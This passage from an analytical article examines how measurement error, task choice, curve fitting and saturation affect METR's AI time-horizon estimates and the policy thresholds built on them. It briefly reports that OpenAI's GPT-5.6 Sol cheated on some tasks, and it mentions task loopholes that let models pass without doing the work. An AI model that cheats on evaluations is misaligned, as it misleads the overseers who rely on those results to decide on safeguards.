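| 32 | 8 hours | 3 | +0.3 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 36 | 16 hours | 4 | −0.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

With the shift and the models' own errors included, the fitted line gives a doubling time of 4.04 months, close to the true 4. Suppose a policy requires safeguards at eight hours. The true level reaches eight hours in month 32, but the fitted line reaches it in month 28.1. By the formula, the shift makes the date four months too early, and the models' own errors happen to make it a tenth of a month later. If the developer had released a hundred models over the same period and tested them all on this suite, the models' own errors would have mattered even less, but the date would still have been four months early.

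A comparison between two models is less reliable than the trend. The models from months 28 and 32 truly differ by one doubling, but their measured levels differ by 1.6 doublings, so the newer one appears to have three times the horizon of the older one instead of twice. The measured gap is too large because the two models' individual errors have opposite signs and there are no other models to average them out. The shared shift does not affect the gap.

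The stretch alone shortens the measured doubling time from 4 months to 3.3. The measured crossing date is correct for a one-hour threshold, two months early for an eight-hour threshold, and four months early for a 64-hour threshold.

Early dates inconvenience a developer, but late dates are dangerous because the developer releases models without the required safeguards. If the shift in the example were −1 instead of +1, this would happen with two models. The model from month 32 would have a measured horizon of about five hours instead of its true eight, and the model from month 36 would have a measured horizon of about seven hours instead of its true 16.

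For long-range forecasts, an error that changes every horizon by the same factor matters much less than an error in the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, and a doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, AI reaches a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1. If every horizon is half as long as measured, that date is delayed by one doubling time, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time is twice as long, the date is delayed by 4.8 years.

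Moss (2026) reached a similar result in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. By allowing tasks of the same length to vary in difficulty, Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten, but that correcting them changes forecasts by no more than about a year. The formula gives nearly the same answer. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 362 days at 109 days per doubling, METR's estimate on its original suite for models since 2024. An error of a year is tolerable in a forecast of the 2030s, but probably not for a developer deciding whether the next release needs safeguards.

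### Turning an interval into days

The same calculation converts a published confidence interval into calendar time. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on Time Horizon 1.1 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which spans about 2.1 doublings (log₂(729/170)). At the doubling time of 131 days that METR estimated for models since 2023 on the same suite, 2.1 doublings take about 275 days, or nine months. METR does not publish this figure.

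Suppose a policy had set a threshold at four hours, and the best models were improving at the measured rate. The interval for Opus 4.5 includes true horizons of both 729 and 170 minutes. If its true horizon was 729 minutes, the best models passed the threshold about 210 days before its release. If it was 170 minutes, they passed the threshold about 65 days after the release.

The interval for Opus 4.5 was not unusual. Of the seven models for which METR listed new intervals when it introduced the suite, o3 had the narrowest, at 1.4 doublings, or 189 days at the same rate. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 had the widest, at 2.2 doublings, or about 292 days. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon paper, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Even this smaller range spans 0.9 doublings, or about 117 days.

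The conversion to calendar time depends on the growth rate. With the 89-day doubling time that METR found for models since 2024, the interval for Opus 4.5 covers about 187 days, and with the long-run figure of 196 days it covers more than 400. When progress is faster, the same measurement error corresponds to fewer days, but the developer also has less time to prepare.

Two further assumptions bias the 275-day figure in opposite directions. It is too high in that it treats the entire interval as a possible shared shift, although part of the interval is error specific to Opus 4.5, which a trend through many models would largely average out. It is too low in that the interval omits some errors that would move every model's horizon together. For example, ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would move horizons by a factor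 of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction.

### Why more attempts help little

The obvious way to shrink an interval is to test more, and the cheapest way to test more is to run each model on the same tasks again. This mostly reduces the wrong error. The standard statistical treatment for language models comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which regards the questions in a test as a random draw from a large, unseen population of possible questions. Suppose a test has *n* independent questions and the model attempts each one *K* times. The variance of its average score (the square of its standard error) is then

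(*V*_task + *V*_attempt/*K*) / *n*

*V*_task measures how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question, and *V*_attempt measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same question. Adding questions reduces both terms, but adding attempts per question reduces only the second.

In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes *V*_task 1/12 and *V*_attempt 1/6. Compared with one attempt, two attempts cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. With eight attempts, roughly what METR uses, the variance is only 25% higher than it would be with infinitely many. Unlimited further attempts would therefore narrow the interval by about 11%, while doubling the number of independent questions would narrow it by 29%.

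More attempts at METR's tasks probably help even less, because METR's results vary less between attempts than Miller's example assumes. If a model's chances of success were spread evenly between 0 and 100% across tasks, eight attempts at a task would all have the same result 22% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened 83% of the time in METR's data. Some of that agreement comes from tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for a given model, but METR's curve accounts for such tasks and predicts only 60%. The remaining 23 percentage points indicate that tasks differ in ways that human time doesn't capture. Once a model has passed or failed a task a few times, evaluators can usually predict the result of the next attempt.

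Another analysis of the same data supports this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports work by Merlet Echavarría on the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average, this length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If attempts at tasks of a given length were independent, each would need an 84% chance of success, and on a METR curve with a slope *β* of 1, the 84% horizon is 5.3 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The observed difference is smaller because repeated attempts at the same task have the same outcome much more often than independent attempts would.

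Attempts at the same task might also agree because of a shared disruption, such as a server fault that spoils several at once. Zhao checked for this by comparing attempts that started close together with attempts at the same task from different times. On Time Horizon 1.1, the estimated extra correlation among attempts that started together was −0.04, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.09, so there is no sign of such a problem. But the test is weak, since it gave a positive result only 5% to 13% of the time in simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1.

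METR also has something close to a direct experiment on how much of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. In January 2026 it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the original tasks in both. The horizon of o3 went from 94 minutes to 78, that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164, and that of Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270. The largest relative change was GPT-4o's, from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, so the new software probably explains some of the difference. Even so, repeating all the attempts moved every horizon by about a third or less, while the ends of the intervals were roughly a factor of two or more from the estimates, so most of the intervals' width evidently comes from the tasks.

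### Why independent families help more

Adding tasks reduces uncertainty only to the extent that the tasks are independent. For tests whose questions come in related groups, Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors. This method, from the social sciences, adds the correlations within each group to the usual calculation. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error for an Anthropic model roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, but rose by only a tenth on the reading test RACE-H.

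Since precision grows with the square root of the number of questions, a standard error three times as large means that the test has the precision of one with about a ninth as many independent questions. DROP's more than 9,000 questions are worth roughly 1,000. Statisticians call this the *effective sample size*. If every family has *m* tasks and two tasks in the same family have a correlation of *ρ*, it is

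*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

METR's 228 tasks form 79 families, an average of 2.9 tasks per family. The suite's effective size, meaning the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision, would be 228 if results within a family were unrelated and 79 if they were always identical. With a correlation of 0.5 within families, it would be about 117, or somewhat fewer because families vary in size. Eight attempts at every task produce more than 1,800 results for each model, but no number of attempts can raise the effective size above 228.

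Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many independent task families, which for METR would mean more than 300. The new families would also have to be of the right difficulty, because a task contributes to a horizon estimate in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of success. A task that the model almost always passes therefore adds almost nothing. For a model like Opus 4.5, the useful new families are those that take people hours, which are the most expensive to build and to time.

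Many evaluators still leave out these corrections. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found in 2026 that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Methods for making the corrections already exist. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for clustered and paired tests of language models and states that every routine in it is decades old.

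### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The correlation that makes a level so hard to pin down is useful for comparing models. Suppose one class of students takes this year's exam and another took last year's. A ten-point difference between them might only mean that last year's exam was easier. If both classes take the same exam, an easy paper helps both. Statisticians call the second method a *paired comparison*, and its variance is

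Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

where Cov(*A*, *B*), the covariance, is positive if the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. Miller recommends calculating the difference between the models on each question and then the standard error of those differences. If both models have the same variance *V* and their scores have a correlation of *r*, the result is 2*V*(1 − *r*). A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance that an unpaired comparison would have. (Miller's own worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half for the values used there.)

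Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied this to more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. On most of them, the variance of a paired difference was close to the variance of a single model's score. By the formula above, *r* is then about 0.5, so about half of the variance in a score is common to both models. Wang suspects this is because developers train models on similar data with similar methods.

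Wang's results also limit the advice about repeated attempts, because more attempts improve a paired comparison between models much more than they improve the estimate of one model's level. Pairing removes much of the error from the choice of questions but none of the randomness in the attempts, so the attempts are usually the larger source of error in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of two models that each get about half the questions right needs a gap of 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many attempts reduces it to between 2 and 4. Further attempts help little once their randomness has averaged out, and METR already gets much of the gain from its six to eight attempts per task.

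However, paired comparisons are awkward to publish. Wang points out that no single error bar per model can be right for every comparison, because the error depends on the pair of models. A chart that shows one interval for each model, as METR's does, makes differences between models look less certain than they are. Readers who see two overlapping intervals may conclude that the models are indistinguishable, even if one did better in almost every redrawn suite.

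Pairing the results of two models on the same tasks does not help evaluators determine whether a model has passed an eight-hour threshold, however many other models they have tested, because a threshold has no task results to pair with the model's.

### How much of the error is common to all models

The direct way to measure how much error the models share would be to run the hierarchical bootstrap on all of them at once. Each redrawn suite gives a horizon for every model, and the correlation between two models' horizons over thousands of redrawn suites is the share of their error that they have in common. METR's table of Time Horizon 1.1 results lists an interval for each model but no correlations, so any estimate has to rely on less direct evidence.

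In his note for METR, Kwa wrote that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" because the models' performance is correlated, but that it still makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best. This is compatible with the paper's description of the errors as "highly correlated", though it sounds much weaker. If two models' errors have a correlation of *r*, the error bar on the difference is √(2(1 − *r*)) times as wide as the error bar on one model. At a correlation of 0.5 the two error bars are equally wide, and at 0.6 the error bar on the difference is only about a tenth narrower.

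The next table applies this to two models with intervals as wide as that of Opus 4.5. It also gives the part of the interval that acts as a shift, which is √*r* times the full 275 days. Both calculations assume that the two models' errors are the same size and roughly normally distributed.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Error bar for the comparison, relative to one model's | Uncertainty in a crossing date from the shift |
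| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0 days |
| 0.38 | 1.11 | 170 days |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 195 days |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 213 days |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 246 days |
| 1 | 0 | 275 days |

Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between models after allowing for task length. This is probably too low for two models of similar ability, because the average includes pairs as far apart as an early GPT-4 and o1. Wang's results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, imply a higher figure. For two models of similar accuracy, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error of a comparison as the randomness in the attempts did. Wang also found that a paired difference has about the same variance as one score. Together, these findings imply a correlation of at least 0.8 between the two models' errors from the choice of questions. But that correlation includes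 everything that makes a question hard, while METR's method already removes the part that human time explains. For neighboring models on METR's tasks, the true figure is likely between these two figures, which also fits Kwa's "a bit smaller".

The shift leaves the date of a crossing uncertain by roughly six to eight months wherever the figure lies between 0.38 and 0.8. The figure matters much more for comparisons between models, because the error bar at 0.8 is little more than half as wide as at 0.38. Even at 0.8, a comparison between two models like Opus 4.5 would have an interval of 1.3 doublings, so evaluators could not distinguish a model 10% better than its predecessor from one 10% worse.

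The correlation also weakens as the gap in capability between models grows, because their horizons depend on different tasks. On a METR curve with a slope of 1, a task eight times shorter than a model's horizon has about 40% of the influence of a task at the horizon, and a task 64 times shorter has about 6%. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and Opus 4.5 one of more than five hours, a factor of about 90. An unlucky choice of ten-hour tasks can therefore distort the measured level of Opus 4.5 while barely affecting GPT-4's. Over a short span of models, the error behaves much like a shift, which moves all measured levels by the same amount, but over several years it can behave like a stretch, which changes the distances between them.

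Some errors do stretch the gaps between models' horizons instead of shifting all the horizons in the same direction. METR found that a mild penalty on steep slopes in its earlier curve-fitting software had shortened the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthened those of strong ones. Random errors in the human times can have a similar effect at the top of the scale, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include a disproportionate number of overestimates. METR estimated that this exaggerates the strongest models' horizons by around 30%, but could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, GPT-4's horizon fell while GPT-5's rose, which no uniform shift could have produced.

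## How far a level moves when tasks, human times or the fitted curve change

METR changed its task suite in January 2026. The models and the formula stayed the same, so any change in a model's horizon had to come from the tasks, their human times, the test software or luck in the attempts. METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and added 73 others. It also changed 53 of the tasks it kept, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

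| Model | Horizon on the old suite, in minutes (95% interval) | Horizon on the new suite | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

METR lists three more models with results on both suites, and their horizons rose by between 7% and 29%. The revision widened the measured gap between GPT-5 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 4.0 doublings to 5.9. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two trends use slightly different sets of models.

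METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals, although the November 2023 GPT-4's new horizon of 3.6 minutes is below its old lower limit of 4.0. The new estimates should have stayed within the intervals easily, because the intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite came from the old one, 102 of them unchanged.

Suppose a policy had required safeguards at a horizon of three hours. On the old suite, the first model that METR measured above three hours was Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025. On the new suite, GPT-5, released in August 2025, measured above three and a half hours. Its developer would have learned in January 2026 that a model it had been selling for five months should have had the safeguards from the start.

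### Tasks or software?

METR moved to new test software at the same time, which could in principle explain the changes. It ran three models on every combination of tasks and software, with these horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | New tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 56 | 59 | 57 |
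| o3 | 94 | 116 | 78 | 119 |

The new software hardly changes horizons on the new tasks. On the old tasks it seemed to shorten o3's horizon by 17%, but that effect disappeared on the new tasks, so at least some of it was probably chance. The new tasks lengthened o3's horizon by 23% under the old software and by 53% under the new. Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only 11% overall because the new tasks lengthened it by 19% but the new software slightly shortened it.

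The experiment can't split the task effect between the tasks METR added and the repairs it made. METR revised the human times for 26 of the tasks it kept, which changes a horizon even if every model performs as before.

### A handful of research problems

The most capable model on METR's chart in March 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In his note for METR setting out the fitting formula, Alexander Barry tested how much that estimate depended on reasonable choices in the analysis.

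One such choice is whether to count tasks whose solutions are public. METR keeps most of its 228 tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but it has published the instructions and solutions for 34. For most models, leaving out these public tasks changes the horizon by 5% to 10% in either direction. For Opus 4.6, the horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems, all of them public. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 had left room for improvement:

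| Research problem (METR's short name) | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning (nanogpt_chat_rl) | 0% | 100% |
| Write programs for coding contests in Rust (rust_codecontests_inference) | 25% | 100% |
| Work out a scaling law from small experiments (small_scaling_law) | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's embedding (fix_embedding) | 50% | 100% |

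Barry concludes that the scores are probably genuine rather than a result of Opus 4.6 having seen the answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other problems that require maximizing a score. Barry also concludes that the episode shows how much a few tasks can matter.

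If the scores are genuine, whether to count them depends on what the threshold is for. There is strong reason to count them toward a threshold for automated AI research, because they come from the tasks in the suite that most resemble that work. If the threshold concerns autonomous work in general, there is less reason to let five optimization problems add almost five hours to a model's level.

### The curve, and why failing easy tasks can help

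METR's logistic curve is one of many that could describe how success declines with task length. Barry tried about ten others. One gives every model the same slope. Another, the "reliability ceiling", assumes that a model has at least a 0.5% chance of failing any task, however easy. In others, the chance of success approaches 100% more slowly as tasks get shorter, or the curve follows the data without a formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from these methods differ by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives give a shorter 50% horizon than METR's curve.

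To find out why, Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

A few careless mistakes on easy tasks are enough to flatten the whole logistic curve. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a task that takes a person one minute, a slope *β* of 0.9 implies about a 1 in 370 chance of failure, while a slope of 0.6 implies about 1 in 50. Real models do occasionally fail such tasks, and each failure is strong evidence against the steeper curve.

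A flatter curve then lengthens the 50% horizon of a strong model. Suppose a model passes 70% of four-hour tasks, so that its odds of success there are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. A curve through that point reaches 50% at

*h* = 4 hours × 2.33^(1/*β*)

which is 10.3 hours for a slope of 0.9 and 16.4 hours for a slope of 0.6. Plenty of failures on much longer tasks would rule out the higher figure, but the suite has no task longer than about 30 hours. The slopes in this example are close to the real ones. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6, and once Barry had removed its mistakes on short tasks, the 80% horizon nearly doubled and the slope rose to roughly 0.9.

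A successor to Opus 4.6 that differed only in making fewer silly mistakes would therefore have a 50% horizon three hours shorter. Other models showed no substantial effect of this kind, and Barry suggests that Opus 4.6 did because it was closest to the end of the suite.

Statisticians can choose between curves by testing how well each predicts results that were not used to fit it. Barry left out one task family at a time, refitted the curves and compared their predictions with the results on the missing family. The curve with one common slope predicted those results best. On METR's figures, it gives Opus 4.6 a level of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with different ways of scoring the predictions, and the common slope beat METR's published method on 11 of 12 measures.

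Nguyen and Fithian then also let the relationship between human time and difficulty bend. They found a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI, so a small gain in ability moves the horizon a long way. For some models from the time of GPT-4, the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the horizons were almost the same as with a straight line and a common slope.

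A threshold at 10 minutes would have been a poor choice because models of nearly equal ability can have horizons well below and well above it. It is unknown whether tasks that take several days contain another flat stretch, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that they don't.

### What an eight-hour task is

The human times also contain errors. Barry estimated that 80% of the times from individual attempts by METR's professionals fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. METR uses estimates when it has no valid human time, as with 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and for these the factor is about 4.

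Barry used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation) to judge how much overestimates among the longest tasks inflate the strongest models' horizons. Because the noise in the human times can't be removed directly, the method adds more and measures the effect. Barry's program created 200 noisier versions of the data at each of several noise levels, refitted the curve each time and recorded how the horizon grew. It then extended that relationship backward to a noise level of zero. If adding as much noise as the data already contain multiplies the horizon by 1.57 on average, removing the existing noise should divide it by 1.57. That reduces 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, which is Barry's result for METR's standard curve.

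With METR's usual method, which fits a separate slope to each model, the corrections for Opus 4.6 range from about 25% to 40%. These figures are rough. When the program doubled the noise, the horizon stayed the same in some versions of the data and became two and a half times as long in others, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of the particular errors in METR's times. The curve with a common slope is much less sensitive, and its horizon falls by only 6%.

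Barry also tried a cruder test, treating every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long. Recent models' horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and some were still above eight hours. Their long horizons therefore don't depend on a few greatly overestimated task lengths.

Some choices about human times would raise the horizons instead. In the January note on limitations, Kwa of METR (2026) estimated that using ordinary averages rather than geometric means would make task times about 25% longer. This would matter less for Opus 4.6 than for weaker models, because most of its critical tasks have only one estimate, so there is nothing to average. METR also discards failed attempts, although giving up after six hours is some evidence that a task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler found that counting those attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Timing faster people would lower the horizons, and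 Kwa expects top engineers, such as the staff of AI laboratories, to be faster than the professionals METR hired.

None of these conventions is wrong, but a policy with a threshold in hours has to choose among them.

### Other kinds of work

All these variations stay within software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied a similar formula to nine existing benchmarks. Where only an overall score was available, as with many of the benchmarks, METR assumed a typical slope and found the horizon that would produce that score. It warns that this makes any single result noisy.

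The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on programming, mathematics contests and science questions. On tasks done by operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter (5.3 to 6.6 doublings), or about a minute or two. Horizons for computer use were growing at a similar rate but were about two years behind. One benchmark's developers traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so poor tools may have been part of the problem. Tesla's self-driving software was improving far more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

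The ratios date from mid-2025 and may have changed a good deal since, but they are so much larger than any difference between curves that even a much smaller gap would matter. If a dangerous activity requires a model both to write software and to navigate unfamiliar programs on a screen, a software horizon is a poor guide to when a model will manage the whole activity, because the weaker skill limits what it can do.

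Some kinds of work have no meaningful horizon, because the method needs longer tasks to be harder for AI. METR found almost no such relationship for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which doesn't correspond to any recognizable 16-hour skill. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, and Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why.

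### When the hard tasks run out

A test is *saturated* when models pass nearly all of it. On an ordinary test, the scores then bunch near the top. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so these scores can hardly rise further.

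A time horizon has no maximum. If a model passed every attempt at every task, a longer horizon would always raise the predicted success rates and improve the fit, so the best estimate would be infinite. A model that fails only a few long tasks gets a finite horizon, but those few failures determine its value. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, compared with 2.1 for Opus 4.5, and corresponds to almost 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Its upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

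Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the measurement for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. In March, METR corrected its curve-fitting software, which lowered the 14.5-hour estimate to 12. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours on May 8, 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The Decoder reported that METR did so because only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. Even if those five tasks were independent and a model passed three of them, an exact 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 15% to 95%.

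The rules for scoring attempts also matter more when a model's horizon is near the top of the suite's range. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, some of its successes involved cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher figure is about nine times the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond the data.

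A saturated suite can still test lower thresholds. If a model passes nearly all the tasks of eight hours or less, evaluators can be confident that it has passed a two-hour threshold. But they can no longer show that it is below a 40-hour threshold, which a developer must show to release the model without the safeguards. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs to attempt one.

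### A threshold of eight hours

Suppose a policy had required stronger safeguards for any model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours or more. Eight hours is a natural choice because it is one working day and was the upper end of Anthropic's former checkpoint for autonomy. The next table shows where Opus 4.6 would have stood under analyses that a competent evaluator could defend. The approximate figures are calculated from percentage changes in Barry's note.

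| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Eight-hour threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | Above |
| Reliability ceiling, all tasks | about 11 h 15 min | Above |
| Weibull curve (borrowed from survival analysis), all tasks | about 11 h 10 min | Above |
| Standard curve, human times capped at eight hours | about 10 to 11 h | Above |
| Common slope, all tasks | about 8 h 20 min | Above |
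| Common slope, corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 51 min | Below |
| Standard curve, corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min | Below |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | Below |
| Reliability ceiling, corrected for noise | 7 h 4 min | Below |
| Weibull curve, corrected for noise | 6 h 49 min | Below |
| Common slope, private tasks only | about 5 h 45 min | Below |
| Any of these four curves, private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 9 min to 5 h 36 min | Below |

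Most of the rows below the threshold involve one or both of the same two changes, so the rows are not independent evidence. Some are also better supported than others. Leaving out the public tasks discards evidence that METR believes is genuine. The common slope predicts unseen results best and is the least sensitive to noise in the human times, so there is a good case for preferring it. It puts Opus 4.6 at 8 hours 20 minutes before the noise correction and 7 hours 51 minutes after it, both too close to the threshold for a measurement like this to show which side the model is on.

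The highest value in the table is 2.3 times the lowest, a difference of 1.2 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the choice of analysis could move the date on which the best models reach an eight-hour horizon by more than five months. The table also leaves out the choices that raise horizons. For example, if counting failed human attempts added 28% to the private-task result, that result would rise from 7 hours 11 minutes to more than 9 hours.

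Barry replies to such worries that reasonable choices "generally still leave us inside the CIs" (METR's confidence intervals), and that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. The table supports this, since every figure is within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours except the very lowest, which miss the lower limit by less than ten minutes. Anyone who had read the interval along with the estimate should not be surprised by these results.

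The new estimates fall within the interval, but so does the eight-hour threshold, so this settles very little about whether the threshold has been reached. The interval describes how one method's result would vary with a different sample of tasks. It doesn't account for the choice of method, and a different method has its own interval around a different center. Most of Barry's alternatives lower the horizon, so their effects don't cancel out as random errors would.

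If the lower half of METR's interval follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, a rough calculation suggests that about one in six redrawn task suites would put Opus 4.6 below eight hours. If the center moves to the noise-corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes, slightly more than half would. An official would probably say that the model had crossed the threshold given the first result, but would have little basis for deciding either way given the second.

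Barry's reply is much stronger for thresholds further from the measured level. Opus 4.6 was above a two-hour threshold in every row of the table and across the whole of METR's interval. It was below a 40-hour threshold in every row, but the interval does not rule out a crossing, because the suite had no tasks of that length that the model could have failed.

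## How reliable the trend is

We can't tell from METR's measurements whether Opus 4.6 had an eight-hour horizon. In his January 2026 note on limitations for METR, Kwa argues that the exact horizon of any one model was never the main result. The paper estimated the slope of the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, and the date when the trend would reach one working month (167 hours), which it put at 2030. The slope estimate has been robust to measurement errors, but the date now looks more than two years too late because progress sped up.

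### Why errors in human times hardly affect the slope

The tasks in METR's original suite range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose the measured human times are twice as long as they should be for the longest tasks and correct for the shortest, with the error growing steadily in between. The true range would then be 12.3 doublings. The measurements would overstate every gap between two models by 8%, so a measured doubling time of 196 days should be about 212 days. The same error would double the measured horizon of a model at the top of the range.

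Kwa makes a similar point about the bottom of the range. He is not concerned about whether GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. Despite this sixfold difference, a straight line from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 5.3 months with the lower figure and 6.4 months with the higher one. A line fitted to all the models would change less, because it would also depend on the other models' horizons.

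ErnestScribbler tested this more thoroughly in a reanalysis posted on November 29, 2026. The reanalysis let the human times vary as much as the evidence behind them allows, accounted for failed attempts, and carried the uncertainty through to the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The systematic error that moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 moves them all by nearly the same factor, so it barely affects the slope of the trend.

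ErnestScribbler kept METR's tasks, so the result can't show whether another suite would give the same trend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* offers some evidence by applying METR's idea to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The horizons are far longer there. GPT-4's is 24 minutes, compared with about 3.5 on METR's suite, and Opus 4.6's is almost 38 hours instead of 12. But the doubling time is 4.8 months, with an interval from 3.8 to 5.8, which includes the 131 days (4.3 months) that METR found for models since 2023. The agreement isn't perfect, since horizons doubled 7.7 times from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 on METR's suite and 6.6 times on WeirdML.

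The argument from the wide range of task lengths is weaker for recent progress, which covers only part of that range. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, has pointed out that if METR's estimates for the long tasks that nobody has timed are systematically too long or too short, it may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. On Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of 5 minutes, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is six doublings in a year and a half, or one every 93 days. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimates, there were only five doublings, or one every 112 days. This increases the recent doubling time by 20%, while the same error would change the long-run doubling time by 8%.

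ErnestScribbler identified a related possible bias but could not test it without more data from METR. If METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would have grown faster than METR's trend suggests.

METR has already corrected one error that did not cancel out across models. According to the March note for METR, a fix to METR's curve-fitting software lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and earlier models' horizons by less. Over a trend of six doublings, this correction lengthens the estimated doubling time by at most 6%.

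### The update of November 2026

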